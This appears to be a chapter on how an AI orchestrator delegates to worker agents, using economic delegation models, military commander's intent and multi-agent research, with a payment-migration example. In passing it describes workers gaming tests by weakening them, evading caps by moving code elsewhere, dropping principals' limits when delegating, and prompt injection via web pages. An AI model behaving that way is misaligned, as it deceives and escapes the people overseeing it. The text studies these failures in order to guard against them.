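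Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that no other binding rule beats the cap in this example, even one that chooses actions partly by lottery. Long discussions and neutral go-betweens can't beat it either. Once *b* passes 1/2, the best rule is a fixed order of 0.5, which leaves no discretion. In other settings, the best limit can have a gap. For example, a principal might allow a small repair or a full rewrite but nothing in between. Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo have studied such cases.

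The cap also has to bind the orchestrator. If the worker's bias is 0.1 and it rewrites 0.5, the orchestrator can work out that 0.4 was right and undo the excess. A worker that expects this will aim for 0.6, which brings back biased reporting. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. These results matter less for a worker that doesn't try to anticipate the orchestrator, since correcting it takes little more than the orchestrator's time.

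### What bias means in a language model

In the economic models, an agent is biased because it has interests of its own, such as wanting an easier job or a larger department. The first three rows of the table can apply to a language model even if it has no such interests, because they depend only on what the worker does. *b* can stand for any consistent difference between what the worker does and what would serve the orchestrator's purpose.

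Misreading the purpose of a task is one source of bias. If the refunds worker is briefed to modernize refunds, it may think the goal is tidy code and rewrite too much every time.

Another source is gaming the measure, which means passing the test of success at the expense of what it is supposed to measure. A worker that has to pass the refund tests might replace difficult code that it should have repaired, or weaken a test that it is failing. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI support for managers' decisions, draws on an older economic point that qualities such as prudence, fairness and safety margins are hard to measure and to write into contracts. A brief has the same weakness. If it rewards passing tests but includes no measure of caution, the worker's choices can drift toward whatever passes the tests.

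Bias can also depend on whom the worker serves. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) splits the expected loss from delegating to an AI into two parts. The first comes from the AI's departure from the average person's best choice, and the second from its failure to adapt to the particular user. If a user's preferences differ from the average by *t* and the AI takes into account a share *ρ* of that difference, the second part is (1 − *ρ*)²*t*². Doubling the difference therefore quadruples this part of the loss. The shop owner whose accounting software reads error messages is unusual in this sense, so a worker that would serve most shops well could serve this one badly.

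### A cap for a bias nobody knows

Setting the cap in the table requires knowing *b*, which an orchestrator seldom does, but an incorrect cap can still be useful. If the orchestrator sets a cap of 0.9 because it expects a bias of 0.1, and the bias is really 0.3, the loss is 0.063. That is more than the 0.054 from the correct cap, but less than the loss from either a fixed order or full discretion. If it instead sets a cap of 0.7 for a worker with a bias of 0.1, the loss is 0.015. That is 50% more than under full discretion, but half the loss from asking the worker under strategic reporting.

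If both biases are equally likely, the best cap is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, or about 0.78. This is slightly tighter than the cap for the average bias of 0.2, because large biases do disproportionate harm. An orchestrator may also not know whether a worker will do too much or too little. If the size of the bias is 0.1, a permitted range from 0.1 to 0.9 keeps the loss at 0.0087 whichever direction the bias takes. The lower limit adds no loss when the worker aims too high, because such a worker never wants less than 0.1.

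Designers can also estimate *b* by giving the worker a hundred old jobs for which they know the right amount of rewriting, and recording how far it overshoots or undershoots each time. The average estimates the bias, and the spread around it shows how erratic the worker is. With a typical spread of 0.2, a hundred jobs would put the estimate within about 0.04 of the true figure 95% of the time. The estimate holds only for similar jobs, and a new brief or model can change the bias.

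The cap must also be enforceable. Software can stop a worker from editing a fourth file, but can't easily stop it from changing what the code in three permitted files means. If the worker disregards the cap half the time, the loss rate at *b* = 0.3 rises from 0.054 to 0.072, which is still below the 0.083 of a fixed order. Even a cap that holds only one time in five does slightly better than a fixed order. But the calculation assumes that a worker at its limit takes the nearest permitted option. A worker that instead looks for a way around the limit, for example by moving the code into a file it may edit, could produce a worse result than a worker with no cap.

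### If workers report honestly

The assumption of strategic reporting fits language models least well. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a worker exaggerates because it wants a particular decision and foresees how the orchestrator will use its report. Many workers may do neither. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) shows how much this assumption matters. In its version of the worked example, misreporting lowers the worker's payoff by *k* times the square of the lie. Once *k* reaches 1/4, the orchestrator does better by asking for a report than by giving full discretion, at every level of bias. Kartik proved this for biases below 3/16 and used numerical calculations for the rest. When *k* is 1/4, a lie lowers the worker's payoff only a quarter as much as a wrong action of the same size, so reports don't have to be perfectly honest for asking to be better. Spot checks could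 have a similar effect on a worker that responds to them.

If the worker reported honestly and in full detail, the orchestrator would learn the right amount exactly and lose nothing. The only drawbacks of asking an honest worker would be the delay and whatever detail the report leaves out. An honest report that only places the right amount in one of *m* equal bands leaves a loss of 1/(12*m*²). At *b* = 0.3, two bands are enough to beat capped discretion, with a loss of 0.021 against 0.054. At *b* = 0.1, the report has to distinguish four bands, since three leave a loss of 0.0093 against the cap's 0.0087. A worker with little bias is therefore worth asking only if it can describe the situation fairly precisely and the answer is worth the wait. Weighing the answer against the wait is part of deciding when a worker must ask.

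An honest worker can still misunderstand the purpose of its task. If it believes that 0.5 is right when 0.4 is, it will recommend 0.5. An orchestrator that follows the recommendation loses *b*², the same as with full discretion, and has also waited for the answer. The orchestrator would do better to ask the worker about the facts, such as which functions call the old library and what else reads their output, and judge the right amount itself.

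### Who decides when the orchestrator can overrule

So far we have assumed that either the worker or the orchestrator makes the decision. In practice, an orchestrator often keeps the right to decide but approves whatever the worker proposes. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. When a superior knows much less than a subordinate and their aims are not too different, the superior does best to approve the subordinate's proposal, so the subordinate has the real authority.

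In their model, the principal learns the value of the possible projects with probability *E* and the agent does so with probability *e*. The principal's favorite project is worth *B* to it, and the agent's favorite is worth *αB* on average, where *α* measures how closely their aims agree. If the amount each side investigates stays the same, keeping formal authority is worth this much more to the principal than handing it over:

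*Ee*(1 − *α*)*B*

The right to decide matters only when both sides are informed and disagree. Suppose an orchestrator checks one proposal in ten closely enough to form its own view, the worker is informed about nine in ten, and *α* is 0.8. The orchestrator's right to overrule is then worth less than 2% of *B*. An orchestrator that reads only summaries has little real authority, no matter how many approvals it requires.

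The worker can further narrow the orchestrator's choice by deciding what to propose. *Behavioural feasible set* applies the distinction to AI systems that offer managers a menu of options, and warns that such a system can gain real authority while the managers still approve everything. *Welfare-Opaque Income*, a 2026 paper on taxation when AI agents act for people, evaluates an agent's choice by the action it took, the user's preferences and the available alternatives. This is a reason for workers to report the options they rejected as well as the one they chose.

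Aghion and Tirole's main argument for giving up formal authority is that people investigate less when they expect a superior to overrule them, so a principal may gain by promising not to interfere. They also show that a superior should take on more subordinates than it can comfortably supervise, because overload makes the promise credible. This argument probably carries over poorly to AI agents. A worker that starts with a fresh context has no memory of its orchestrator's past interference, and it has no obvious reason to adjust its effort according to who has the last word. If its effort stays the same, an overloaded orchestrator loses control without gaining anything.

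Their advice on which decisions to delegate carries over better. A principal should hand down decisions that matter little to it, that it can trust the agent to make, or that it has no special knowledge about. They observe that companies traditionally leave purchasing and manufacturing to divisions but keep advertising and union bargaining at headquarters, since these affect the rest of the firm. They also find that a principal in a hurry investigates less before approving, so an orchestrator with a deadline should expect its workers to have more real authority than its rules give them.

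### Allowing for mistakes

Workers also make random errors. If a worker's errors in judging the right amount have a typical size (standard deviation) of *s*, the average loss from full discretion is about *b*² + *s*². At *b* = 0.1, full discretion still does better than a fixed order until *s* reaches about 0.27. A high *s* is a reason to get a second opinion, because averaging independent judgments reduces random error, though not a shared bias. It isn't by itself a reason to ask the worker for a report instead of delegating, because the worker's honest reports would contain the same errors.

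The formula also shows why the best-aligned worker is not always the best choice. A worker with a bias of 0.1 and a typical error of 0.2 has an expected loss of 0.050, while one with a bias of 0.2 and a typical error of 0.05 has an expected loss of 0.043. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that, for AI systems in general, delegating particular kinds of problem to a moderately misaligned agent can be rational if the agent is more accurate than the principal or has a wider reach. The argument concerns expected losses, and it is weakest where a single bad outcome would be disastrous. Squared loss on a scale from 0 to 1 can never exceed 1, so it can't capture the damage done by a worker that deletes the shop's payment records.

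### When two workers' choices must fit together

The model changes most when workers depend on one another. Suppose the checkout and refunds workers each choose a number and can see only their own right answer. A gap between their choices adds *k* times the square of the gap to the total loss, so *k* measures coupling. If neither worker knows what the other is doing and both have full discretion, their total expected loss is 2*b*² + *k*/6. Giving both the same fixed order leaves no gap and results in an expected loss of 1/6. Full discretion is therefore better only while *k* is below 0.88 when *b* = 0.1, and it is never better when *b* = 0.3.

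An orchestrator that gets full and honest reports from both workers can balance the two needs, with a loss of *k*/(6 + 12*k*). When *k* is 1, a mismatch matters as much as a miss, and the loss is 0.056, compared with 0.167 for fixed orders and 0.187 for full discretion at *b* = 0.1. When the workers' tasks are coupled, asking for reports can therefore be worthwhile even if the bias is small, which supports letting the orchestrator decide questions such as rounding.

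In *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They modeled a company with two divisions, where each manager knows their own division's local conditions and cares more about its profits than about the other division's. If managers put less than 17/28 (about 61%) of the weight on their own division's profits, where 50% means no bias, decentralization performs better however important coordination is. Centralization performs better only when both the bias and the need for coordination are large.

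The reason is that when coordination matters more, headquarters gives less weight to each division's local conditions, so managers exaggerate those conditions more and headquarters learns less. By contrast, managers who decide for themselves have less reason to exaggerate, because each needs to know what the other will do and so listens more. Both effects depend on managers reporting strategically, and the second also requires them to talk to each other. Workers in many AI systems have no contact with one another, and honest ones would tell the orchestrator the truth anyway. The result is therefore a better argument for letting workers exchange information when their tasks depend on each other than for giving isolated workers more freedom.

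An orchestrator can also make one worker's limits depend on another's information. *Optimal Contingent Delegation* (Gan, Hu and Weng, 2022) studies a principal who cares about coordination and two agents who care only about fitting their own circumstances. The principal sets each agent's limits partly based on the other's report, and under some conditions the best limit is again a single range. In the payment job, the checkout worker could report which rounding methods the new library supports at checkout, and the orchestrator could then let the refunds worker choose among the methods compatible with those. The refunds worker would have to wait for that report, but it could read its own part of the code in the meantime.

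## Writing a brief that a worker can adapt

Once an orchestrator has decided what a worker may settle for itself, it has to put that decision in writing. Ordinary programs often exchange data under a typed contract, which rejects a message if a required field is missing, but an orchestrator and a worker usually have only a prompt in everyday language. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on personal AI agents, points out that a correct assignment therefore depends on the orchestrator's wording. Armies have long had the same difficulty with written orders, and one of their main remedies is the commander's intent.

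### The parts of a commander's intent

A written intent is a concise statement of an operation's purpose, key tasks and desired end state, according to *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014). The purpose is the reason for the operation. The key tasks are what the force must do whichever plan it follows, and the end state is the situation that should exist when the operation is over.

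Suppose a commander orders a company to hold a bridge so that a supply column can cross before nightfall. If the bridge collapses, the company can look for a ford because it knows why it was sent there. Without knowing about the column, it might keep defending the site even though nothing could cross there.

Military writers disagree about exactly what a statement of intent should contain. The Australian Defence Force's definition, quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), is "purpose, method and end state". Colonel Bernd Horn, in a chapter of Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008), leaves out method and adds acceptable risk. Including method is risky because it can crowd out the rest. One American brigade commander, who took pride in clear intent statements, wrote a long one for an exercise that consisted mostly of instructions to each unit. When a battalion commander later asked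 for clarification, the brigade commander gave what was probably a better statement of intent, replying with some frustration that if the battalion got its part wrong, another task force would not be able to get through.

In *Initiative and Intent*, a 1997 US Army monograph, Ryan asks what a subordinate needs to know to act well without orders. Willingness and authority aren't enough, because a subordinate who knows nothing of the wider operation can make a choice that works locally but harms a neighboring unit. Ryan notes that American commanders therefore worked out their own missions by studying the orders and intent of commanders up to two levels above them. In the payment example, the shop owner is two levels above the refunds worker, so the brief should include the owner's aim as well as the orchestrator's.

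Even a good statement of intent leaves a lot out. Orvis and colleagues use the term "implicit intent" for the expectations and constraints a commander has in mind but doesn't write down. Two commanders could issue the same statement and want different things. Soldiers learn these expectations slowly, often by making mistakes. A new worker has no such history with its orchestrator, so its brief must spell out more than a familiar human subordinate would need.

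### Two orders with opposite faults

At Balaclava in Crimea in 1854, the British commander Lord Raglan saw from high ground that Russian troops seemed about to remove guns they had captured on a nearby ridge. He ordered the cavalry to advance rapidly to the front and "try to prevent the enemy carrying away the guns". Lord Lucan, who commanded the cavalry in the valley below, couldn't see those guns. When he asked which ones Raglan meant, Captain Louis Nolan, who had brought the order, gestured vaguely toward the far end of the valley. Lucan sent the Light Brigade against a Russian battery there instead. Its more than 600 men came under fire from the front and both sides, and more than 100 of them died.

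The order required immediate action but left the target unclear. Raglan later blamed Lucan for thinking he had to attack at any cost. Lucan blamed the order and Nolan, who had died at the start of the charge. Historians still disagree about how to divide the blame among the three. An orchestrator can easily repeat Raglan's mistake, because it writes its briefs after reading files that the worker hasn't seen. It may think "the failing test" is clear because it knows which test it means, just as Raglan knew which guns he meant.

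Robert E. Lee's order to Richard Ewell at Gettysburg had the opposite fault. On 1 July 1863, the first day of the battle, Confederate troops drove Union forces through the town and onto Cemetery Hill. Lee told Ewell to take the hill if practicable, but to avoid a general engagement until the rest of the army arrived. Lee made the target clear but did not say how much the hill was worth. An assault could easily have started the general engagement he wanted to postpone, so Ewell had to guess whether taking the hill mattered more than avoiding one. Ewell did not attack, because he decided that his tired troops could not take the hill without support, which Lee could not provide. The Union army kept the hill and won the battle two days later.

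Douglas Southall Freeman, a biographer of Lee, faulted Ewell for indecision, while Edwin Coddington, who wrote a standard history of the campaign, held Lee responsible. Ewell's critics often argue that Stonewall Jackson, his predecessor, would have attacked. If they are right, Lee was still relying on an understanding he had built with Jackson, who had died that May. An orchestrator that tells a worker to improve the code "where appropriate" similarly relies on an understanding the worker may not share. A sentence about priorities, such as one saying that correct refunds matter more than finishing today, would supply much of it.

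### An experiment with sixteen company commanders

Even clear wording may not be enough. In *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, Shattuck tested how well commanders communicated their intent in four active US Army battalions (two armor, one mechanized infantry and one cavalry). Each battalion commander received a realistic order to defend an area and prepare to counterattack. The commander and staff had a week to write their own order, including a statement of intent, for four company commanders. The company commanders then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back to the battalion commander.

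Shattuck next wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could not complete their assigned mission but could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aims. In the other, they had completed it easily and had to decide what to do next. In both, the battalion commander's statement of intent contained enough information to guide a decision. The battalion commanders first described what they expected their subordinates to do. The company commanders then said what they would do, and the battalion commanders judged whether this matched their expectations.

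There were 32 episodes, two reports for each of 16 company commanders. The battalion commanders judged that the response matched their intent in 17 episodes, or 53%. In three of those, the company commander had misread the information and arrived at the right action by accident. In three more, the response differed substantially from what the battalion commander had described, but the battalion commander accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Excluding these six leaves 11 matches, or 34% of the episodes.

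The successful company commanders began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the statement of intent and standard procedures, and recognized that they had to coordinate with neighboring units before acting. The unsuccessful ones generally did not mention the statement of intent. Some stuck to their assigned mission after events had made it obsolete, and others waited for more information. Some also understood a term such as "delay" differently from their superior.

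The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between a week and 21 months, and longer service did not appear to help. This is some evidence against the idea that shared understanding grows with time, although sixteen officers are too few to rule out a modest effect. The 34% is also imprecise. Even if all 32 episodes were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 52%. But the officers shared a profession, a doctrine and years of training, and most of them still failed to act as their commander intended.

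### What a backbrief should test

In a backbrief, a subordinate explains to the commander how they plan to carry out the mission before they act, so the commander can correct any misunderstanding while that is still easy. The company commanders in Shattuck's experiment had all briefed their plans back, but most of their later responses still did not match. An officer can explain a plan well without understanding what should happen if it fails.

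Orvis and colleagues developed a way to test that kind of understanding. They gave leaders a pocket-sized folding card for running short discussions with their subordinates. The leader describes a scenario, changes it with a "what if" question, and asks what the subordinate would decide and why. Interviews had shown that many leaders tended to ask one such question after another without finding out why an answer did or didn't fit their intent. In a trial with 166 soldiers in 49 teams, agreement about the commander's intent and team cohesion both improved after two hours of using the card. The trial shows that practice can bring a team's interpretations closer together, but it doesn't show that the teams then fought better.

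An orchestrator can use the same method by asking the worker, before it changes anything, to explain the purpose in its own words, outline its plan and answer one or two questions about what it would do if the plan failed. Asking for reasons helps catch answers that are right by coincidence. To avoid accepting an answer that is only roughly right, the orchestrator should first write down the answers it expects, as Shattuck had the battalion commanders do. A backbrief adds an exchange, so it makes little sense for a quick search that the orchestrator could repeat, but it is worthwhile before a long job or one that is hard to undo.

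Designers should make the backbrief a required step instead of expecting agents to think of it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs with recent models and reports no case in which an agent, on its own initiative, checked another agent's factual claim against a source. Those agents represented different people or organizations, unlike an orchestrator and its workers, but there is no obvious reason to expect much more checking inside a single team.

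### Open and closed delegation

*Towards a Theory of Delegation for Agent-Based Systems* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 1998) describes a task as an action together with the goal it serves. In closed delegation, the delegator specifies the action completely and the other agent only has to carry it out. In open delegation, the delegator specifies the goal, perhaps with part of a plan, and the other agent works out the rest. These are the ends of a range, much like detailed command and mission command. But Castelfranchi and Falcone apply them to individual tasks, and a single brief can contain both.

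They also distinguish several ways of responding to a request. Suppose the refunds worker is following a conversion list, and one old call has no good equivalent. A worker giving only literal help uses the nearest replacement on the list, even if some refunds then fail. A worker giving critical help changes the method to achieve the goal, perhaps by combining two new calls. A worker can also overhelp, for example by redesigning the refund page.

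A worker can't give critical help unless it knows the goal, which is the main argument for including the purpose even in a fairly closed brief. But the purpose also gives the worker more to interpret. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), a paper on military uses of AI, argues that agents based on language models reinterpret a commander's intent as they form and reorder their own sub-goals in changing circumstances. According to the paper, this risk can't be removed from decisions about the use of force. In a payment migration, key tasks and limits can reduce the risk by ruling out some interpretations that a general purpose would allow.

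### How briefs between AI agents go wrong

Anthropic's research system had trouble with delegation at first. According to the company's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, early versions started 50 workers for simple queries and searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. ZenML's *Building a multi agent research system for complex information tasks* gives "research the semiconductor shortage" as an example of an early brief. ByteByteGo reports that workers given such vague briefs duplicated one another's work or left gaps.

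Anthropic's remedy for the duplication was to give every worker an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The orchestrator started the 50 workers before any of them had read a brief, so preventing that required giving the orchestrator better instructions on how to divide a job.

A lecture at UT Austin turns Anthropic's four elements into a sample brief. The worker must find out why a PDF of a schedule is out of date and return the cause, the file and line that prove it, and one minimal fix. It may search two folders but not edit anything, and it must stop once it has a testable cause or after 12 minutes. This is a good brief for a short diagnosis, but it leaves out why anyone needs the schedule. A worker that also had to make the repair would need to know whether students were waiting for a correct copy that evening. If they were, replacing the file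 by hand might be better than repairing the process that generates it.

Other formats come closer to a commander's intent. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) recommends stating the outcome, the context, the boundaries and the evidence that will prove the work is finished. In *RobotUse* (2026), a main agent gives the worker a sub-goal, its constraints and the relevant context. The worker reports back when it has finished, or when it can't make progress without reconsidering the sub-goal or its constraints. Its report covers the outcome, the reason for it, any revisions and any unresolved problems.

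*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) classified failures in 1,642 recorded runs and put 44.2% of them under "system design issues". That category covers problems with specifications, but it also includes agents that repeated completed steps or didn't notice they had finished, so 44.2% is not the share caused by bad briefs. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) takes a higher figure from the same research, 79%, which combines specification and coordination problems. In Cemri and colleagues' count, 6.8% of failures were agents failing to ask for clarification. All these results come from older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they are a poor guide to how often current systems fail.

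*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on lists of simple factual questions, such as the release years of five books. In one arrangement, a single agent searched the web itself. In another, an orchestrator had to pass each question to a worker that could search. Both arrangements averaged 77% accuracy on facts from before the models' training ended. On more recent facts, the single agent averaged 75% and the orchestrator with workers averaged 66%, which fell to 64% when the orchestrator could choose whether to delegate.

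One cause was that orchestrators added incorrect details to their briefs. When asked about the 2026 novel *The Night We Met*, GPT-5 told its worker to find the release year of a song with the same title. The worker correctly answered 2015, which was wrong for the book. In another case, GPT-5 described the 2026 novel *The Calamity Club* as a film. The worker found evidence for the novel three times but guessed 1913, and the orchestrator accepted the answer. When GPT-5 had to delegate and specified what kind of work a title was, it was right 93% of the time for older books and 6% for recent ones.

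The other titles on each list were also books, but a worker given only one title didn't have that clue. An orchestrator could have passed on the user's exact question and marked "song" as a guess. It would still not have known when a worker's searches had failed. When a website refused access, single agents still answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% when an orchestrator had to delegate. Telling workers to report such failures produced only limited gains.

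Orchestrators also leave out exact details that a worker needs. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models build AI agents for businesses. In its standard setup, an orchestrator talks to the customer and a coding worker sees only the orchestrator's written instructions. In about 10% of builds, the orchestrator left out the exact names of the fields that the finished program had to read or return. These names must match exactly. One program, built by Claude Haiku 4.5, failed before its test began because it expected a field called "message" and received one called "messages". The strongest models did not leave out these names, so the problem may become rarer.

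Stronger models still make mistakes when they delegate. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested several models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and found that agents delegating part of a task often dropped, narrowed or broadened limits set by their principals, such as price ceilings and approval requirements. Some agents also asked another agent to analyze documents they hadn't shared with it. Some recipients pointed out the mistake, while others made assumptions about the missing information without saying so. A brief should therefore list what the worker has been given and ask it to report anything missing.

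### One brief, rewritten line by line

Here is how an orchestrator might improve a poor brief for the refunds worker.

| Part | Poor brief | Rewritten brief |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Purpose | Move refunds to the new payment library. | The shop is changing payment vendors. Customers must keep getting correct refunds, and everything that relies on refunds must keep working. |
| Starting point | The refund code is in three files. | I found calls to the old library in the three files listed below. I haven't searched the scheduled jobs, so there may be more. |
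| Key tasks | Follow best practices. | Replace every call to the old library in the refund code. Round partial amounts as the shared payments document specifies. Keep the wording of the refund error messages, because the accounting department's software reads it. |
| Limits | Don't break anything. | Leave checkout, subscriptions and the format of stored payment records alone. Other workers depend on them. |
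| End state | Make sure the tests pass. | The existing refund tests pass, and you haven't changed them. A full, a partial and a declined refund each behave correctly on the vendor's test system. No refund code calls the old library. |
| If the plan fails | (nothing) | If the new library lacks a feature we need, use any design within the refund code that keeps refunds correct. If there isn't one, stop and tell me what you found. A late answer is better than a wrong refund. |
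| Report | Tell me when you're done. | List any choice that affects other parts of the shop, anything you couldn't test and anything in this brief that turned out to be wrong. |

The poor brief is vague where the worker needs precision. "Follow best practices" might even encourage the worker to tidy up the error messages. The brief also states a guess about the three files as a fact, so a careful worker could follow it and miss a scheduled job that still calls the old library.

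The rewritten brief gives the worker no discretion over rounding and error messages but lets it design the refund code. Its end state requires working refunds as well as passing tests, so the worker can't succeed by passing the tests alone. The sentence about a late answer specifies what the worker should give up first, which Lee's order did not do for Ewell.

The new brief is about 200 words long, which is much longer than the old one but not unusual for a military intent statement. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 of these statements from the US Army, and they ranged from 21 to 484 words. Even with the new brief, software should enforce the most important limits.

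### The refunds worker's backbrief

Before the worker edits anything, the orchestrator asks it what it understands the purpose to be, what it plans to do, and what it would do if the new library reported a kind of failure that the old one never did. The orchestrator notes the answer it expects, which is that the accounting software must be able to read every refund failure.

The worker explains the purpose correctly. It plans to replace the calls one file at a time, search the scheduled jobs for other calls, and leave the existing error messages unchanged. For each new kind of failure, it will write a message in the same style.

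That plan is consistent with every line of the brief, but it could break the accounting software, which may not recognize a new message. The worker took the instruction to mean that it must not edit the old messages, while the orchestrator meant that the software must be able to process any message that appears. If the orchestrator had merely asked the worker to repeat the instructions, the worker would have promised to keep the wording, and both would have thought they agreed.

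The orchestrator can now correct the brief to say that every failure must produce one of the existing messages and that the worker can record extra detail in a separate log. If no existing message fits, the worker should list the case and leave it unresolved until the orchestrator asks the shop owner how the accounting software handles unknown messages. The orchestrator should also add the rule to the shared payments document, because the subscriptions worker may have to handle failed refunds when customers cancel.

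## Setting limits and passing authority down the chain

The rewritten brief includes an instruction to leave checkout alone, but the refunds worker could still change a checkout file. The instruction is a stated limit, which exists only in the brief. Making the checkout folder read-only would turn it into an enforced limit, which software applies to the worker's actions.

A stated limit works only when the model follows it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why the company's models don't fully follow even its own published rules. Training can lag behind the rules or accidentally teach the opposite behavior. It also can't cover every situation, and a model may behave correctly in training for reasons that cause it to behave incorrectly elsewhere. The chance of a violation also grows with the number of workers. If each of a hundred workers has a 1%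 chance of ignoring a limit, and their errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

### Which limits software should enforce

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behavior Anthropic wants from its models, generally favors good judgment over strict rules. It makes exceptions where errors would have very serious consequences, where a model's judgment may not be robust enough, and where the lack of a firm rule would encourage manipulation. These exceptions concern rules for the model to follow, but the same tests help identify limits that software should enforce, provided the software can recognize a violation.

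| Risk in the payment job | Main safeguard | Reason |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Deleting stored payment records | Software gives the worker no access to the live database | The shop may be unable to recover them |
| Charging real customers | Software gives the worker a password for the vendor's test system only | One mistake reaches the public |
| Sending customer data to an outsider | Software blocks all websites except the vendor's | A web page could contain instructions meant to trick the worker |
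| Overspending | Software stops the worker when its budget runs out | Software can count money more reliably than a model can |
| Rewriting more refund code than necessary | The brief explains the purpose and the limits | Software can't judge how much is necessary |

The brief should mention the enforced limits too. Otherwise the worker may treat a blocked action as an error to fix and waste its budget looking for another way to do it.

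OpenAI uses several layers of protection for the persistent agents it runs itself: trusted services that manage the agents, sandboxes that restrict what an agent can reach, automatic review, a separate identity for each agent, and monitoring. If an agent ignores an instruction, these layers may still limit the damage.

### What OpenAI's Model Spec required

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added rules about an agent's scope in September 2025, as its models began to take more actions in the world. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* required the agent and the user to agree on which sub-goals the agent could pursue, which side effects were acceptable, and when it had to pause for clarification or approval. Side effects included spending money, deleting files, sending emails and using another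 agent.

A product's design could set the scope, or the agent could negotiate it with the user. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. The agent proposes a budget of $4,000, lists the flights, hotel and local transport it will arrange, and promises to finish within 24 hours. The user can correct any of this before the agent starts.

The agent then had to stay within the scope, even if going outside it seemed best for the user. Only the original user or developer could approve a wider scope. This rule was much stricter than the 1933 German manual, which let a leader change a mission first and report afterwards. The OpenAI rule prevents some useful initiative, but the user knows in advance what the agent may do.

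Every scope also needed a shutdown timer, after which the agent had to stop until someone confirmed a new scope. OpenAI suggested a partly structured record with fields for the allowed tools, limits on those tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, plus free text for anything else. A platform can check an action against such a record and audit it later. The record had no fields for who had granted the authority or whether the agent could pass it on. A designer who wants software to check those things should add fields for them rather than rely on the free text.

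An agent could not start other agents without explicit authorization. If it did delegate, it had to ensure that its workers, and any workers below them, kept to the same scope and respected later changes, including requests to stop work. This prevents an orchestrator from escaping its limits by handing a forbidden task to a worker. But the workers must share one budget rather than each receive a copy of it. If the travel agent gave its full $4,000 budget to each of three workers, for flights, hotels and local transport, they could spend $12,000 without any of them exceeding its own limit.

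Stopping an agent halfway through a change can cause damage. OpenAI therefore told agents to prefer reversible actions and to prepare for a sudden shutdown before taking irreversible ones, such as by backing up the data, trying a dry run or recording how to undo each step. When a user asks an agent to delete old promotional emails, for instance, the Model Spec's preferred response is to offer to archive them instead.

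OpenAI has revised its Model Spec several times since, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar overall. The control of side effects is now a user-level principle, so users can explicitly override it. OpenAI now also tells models not to get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that, in a new section on human oversight, OpenAI tells models not to evade monitoring, correction or shutdown.

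### How Claude's constitution treats an orchestrator

Anthropic's constitution assigns authority according to an agent's role in the conversation. Claude should give weight to instructions from its principals, who are Anthropic, operators (the businesses and developers that build on Claude) and users. When one instance of Claude (the orchestrator) directs others, it acts as an operator, a user or both for each worker, so the workers should give weight to its instructions. The orchestrator should treat the workers' reports as information, and doesn't have to obey any instructions in them.

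This rule, like Claude Code's labels on workers' reports, guards against instructions that a worker picks up from a web page, such as a vendor's advice to turn off fraud checks during installation. If the orchestrator treated a worker's report as an order, anyone who could influence that worker could also influence the orchestrator and, through it, all the other workers.

The same arrangement can accidentally increase a user's authority. A user's request to Claude carries a user's authority, but if the orchestrator passes it on while acting as the worker's operator, the worker may trust it more. The worker also can't see any restrictions that the original operator placed on the user. Under the constitution, operators can't give users more permissions than the operators themselves have. Designers should apply the same principle to orchestrators by attaching the user's restrictions to every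 brief that results from the request.

Under the October 2025 Model Spec, by contrast, a message's authority depended on the role the application assigned it. A brief sent as a developer message outranked one sent as a user message. Tool outputs had no authority by default, though OpenAI allowed some of them implicit authority where that fitted the user's intent and avoided unintended side effects. A designer could therefore change how much weight a worker gave its brief by switching the brief's role, without rewording it.

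Askell and colleagues promise more guidance on systems with several agents. As of late November 2026, the web version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* still described itself as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude.

### When a worker doubts an instruction

Suppose the orchestrator tells the refunds worker that the owner has approved deleting the old refund log. The worker hasn't seen the owner's conversation with the orchestrator. The owner may have approved the deletion, or the orchestrator may have misunderstood a remark or been fooled by a web page.

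Claude's constitution tells the worker to treat an operator roughly as an employee treats a fairly trusted manager, following unexplained instructions if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt it should get. The worker may also object or refuse to do something seriously wrong. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec told agents to lean toward asking the user before any costly action if the source of an instruction was unclear.

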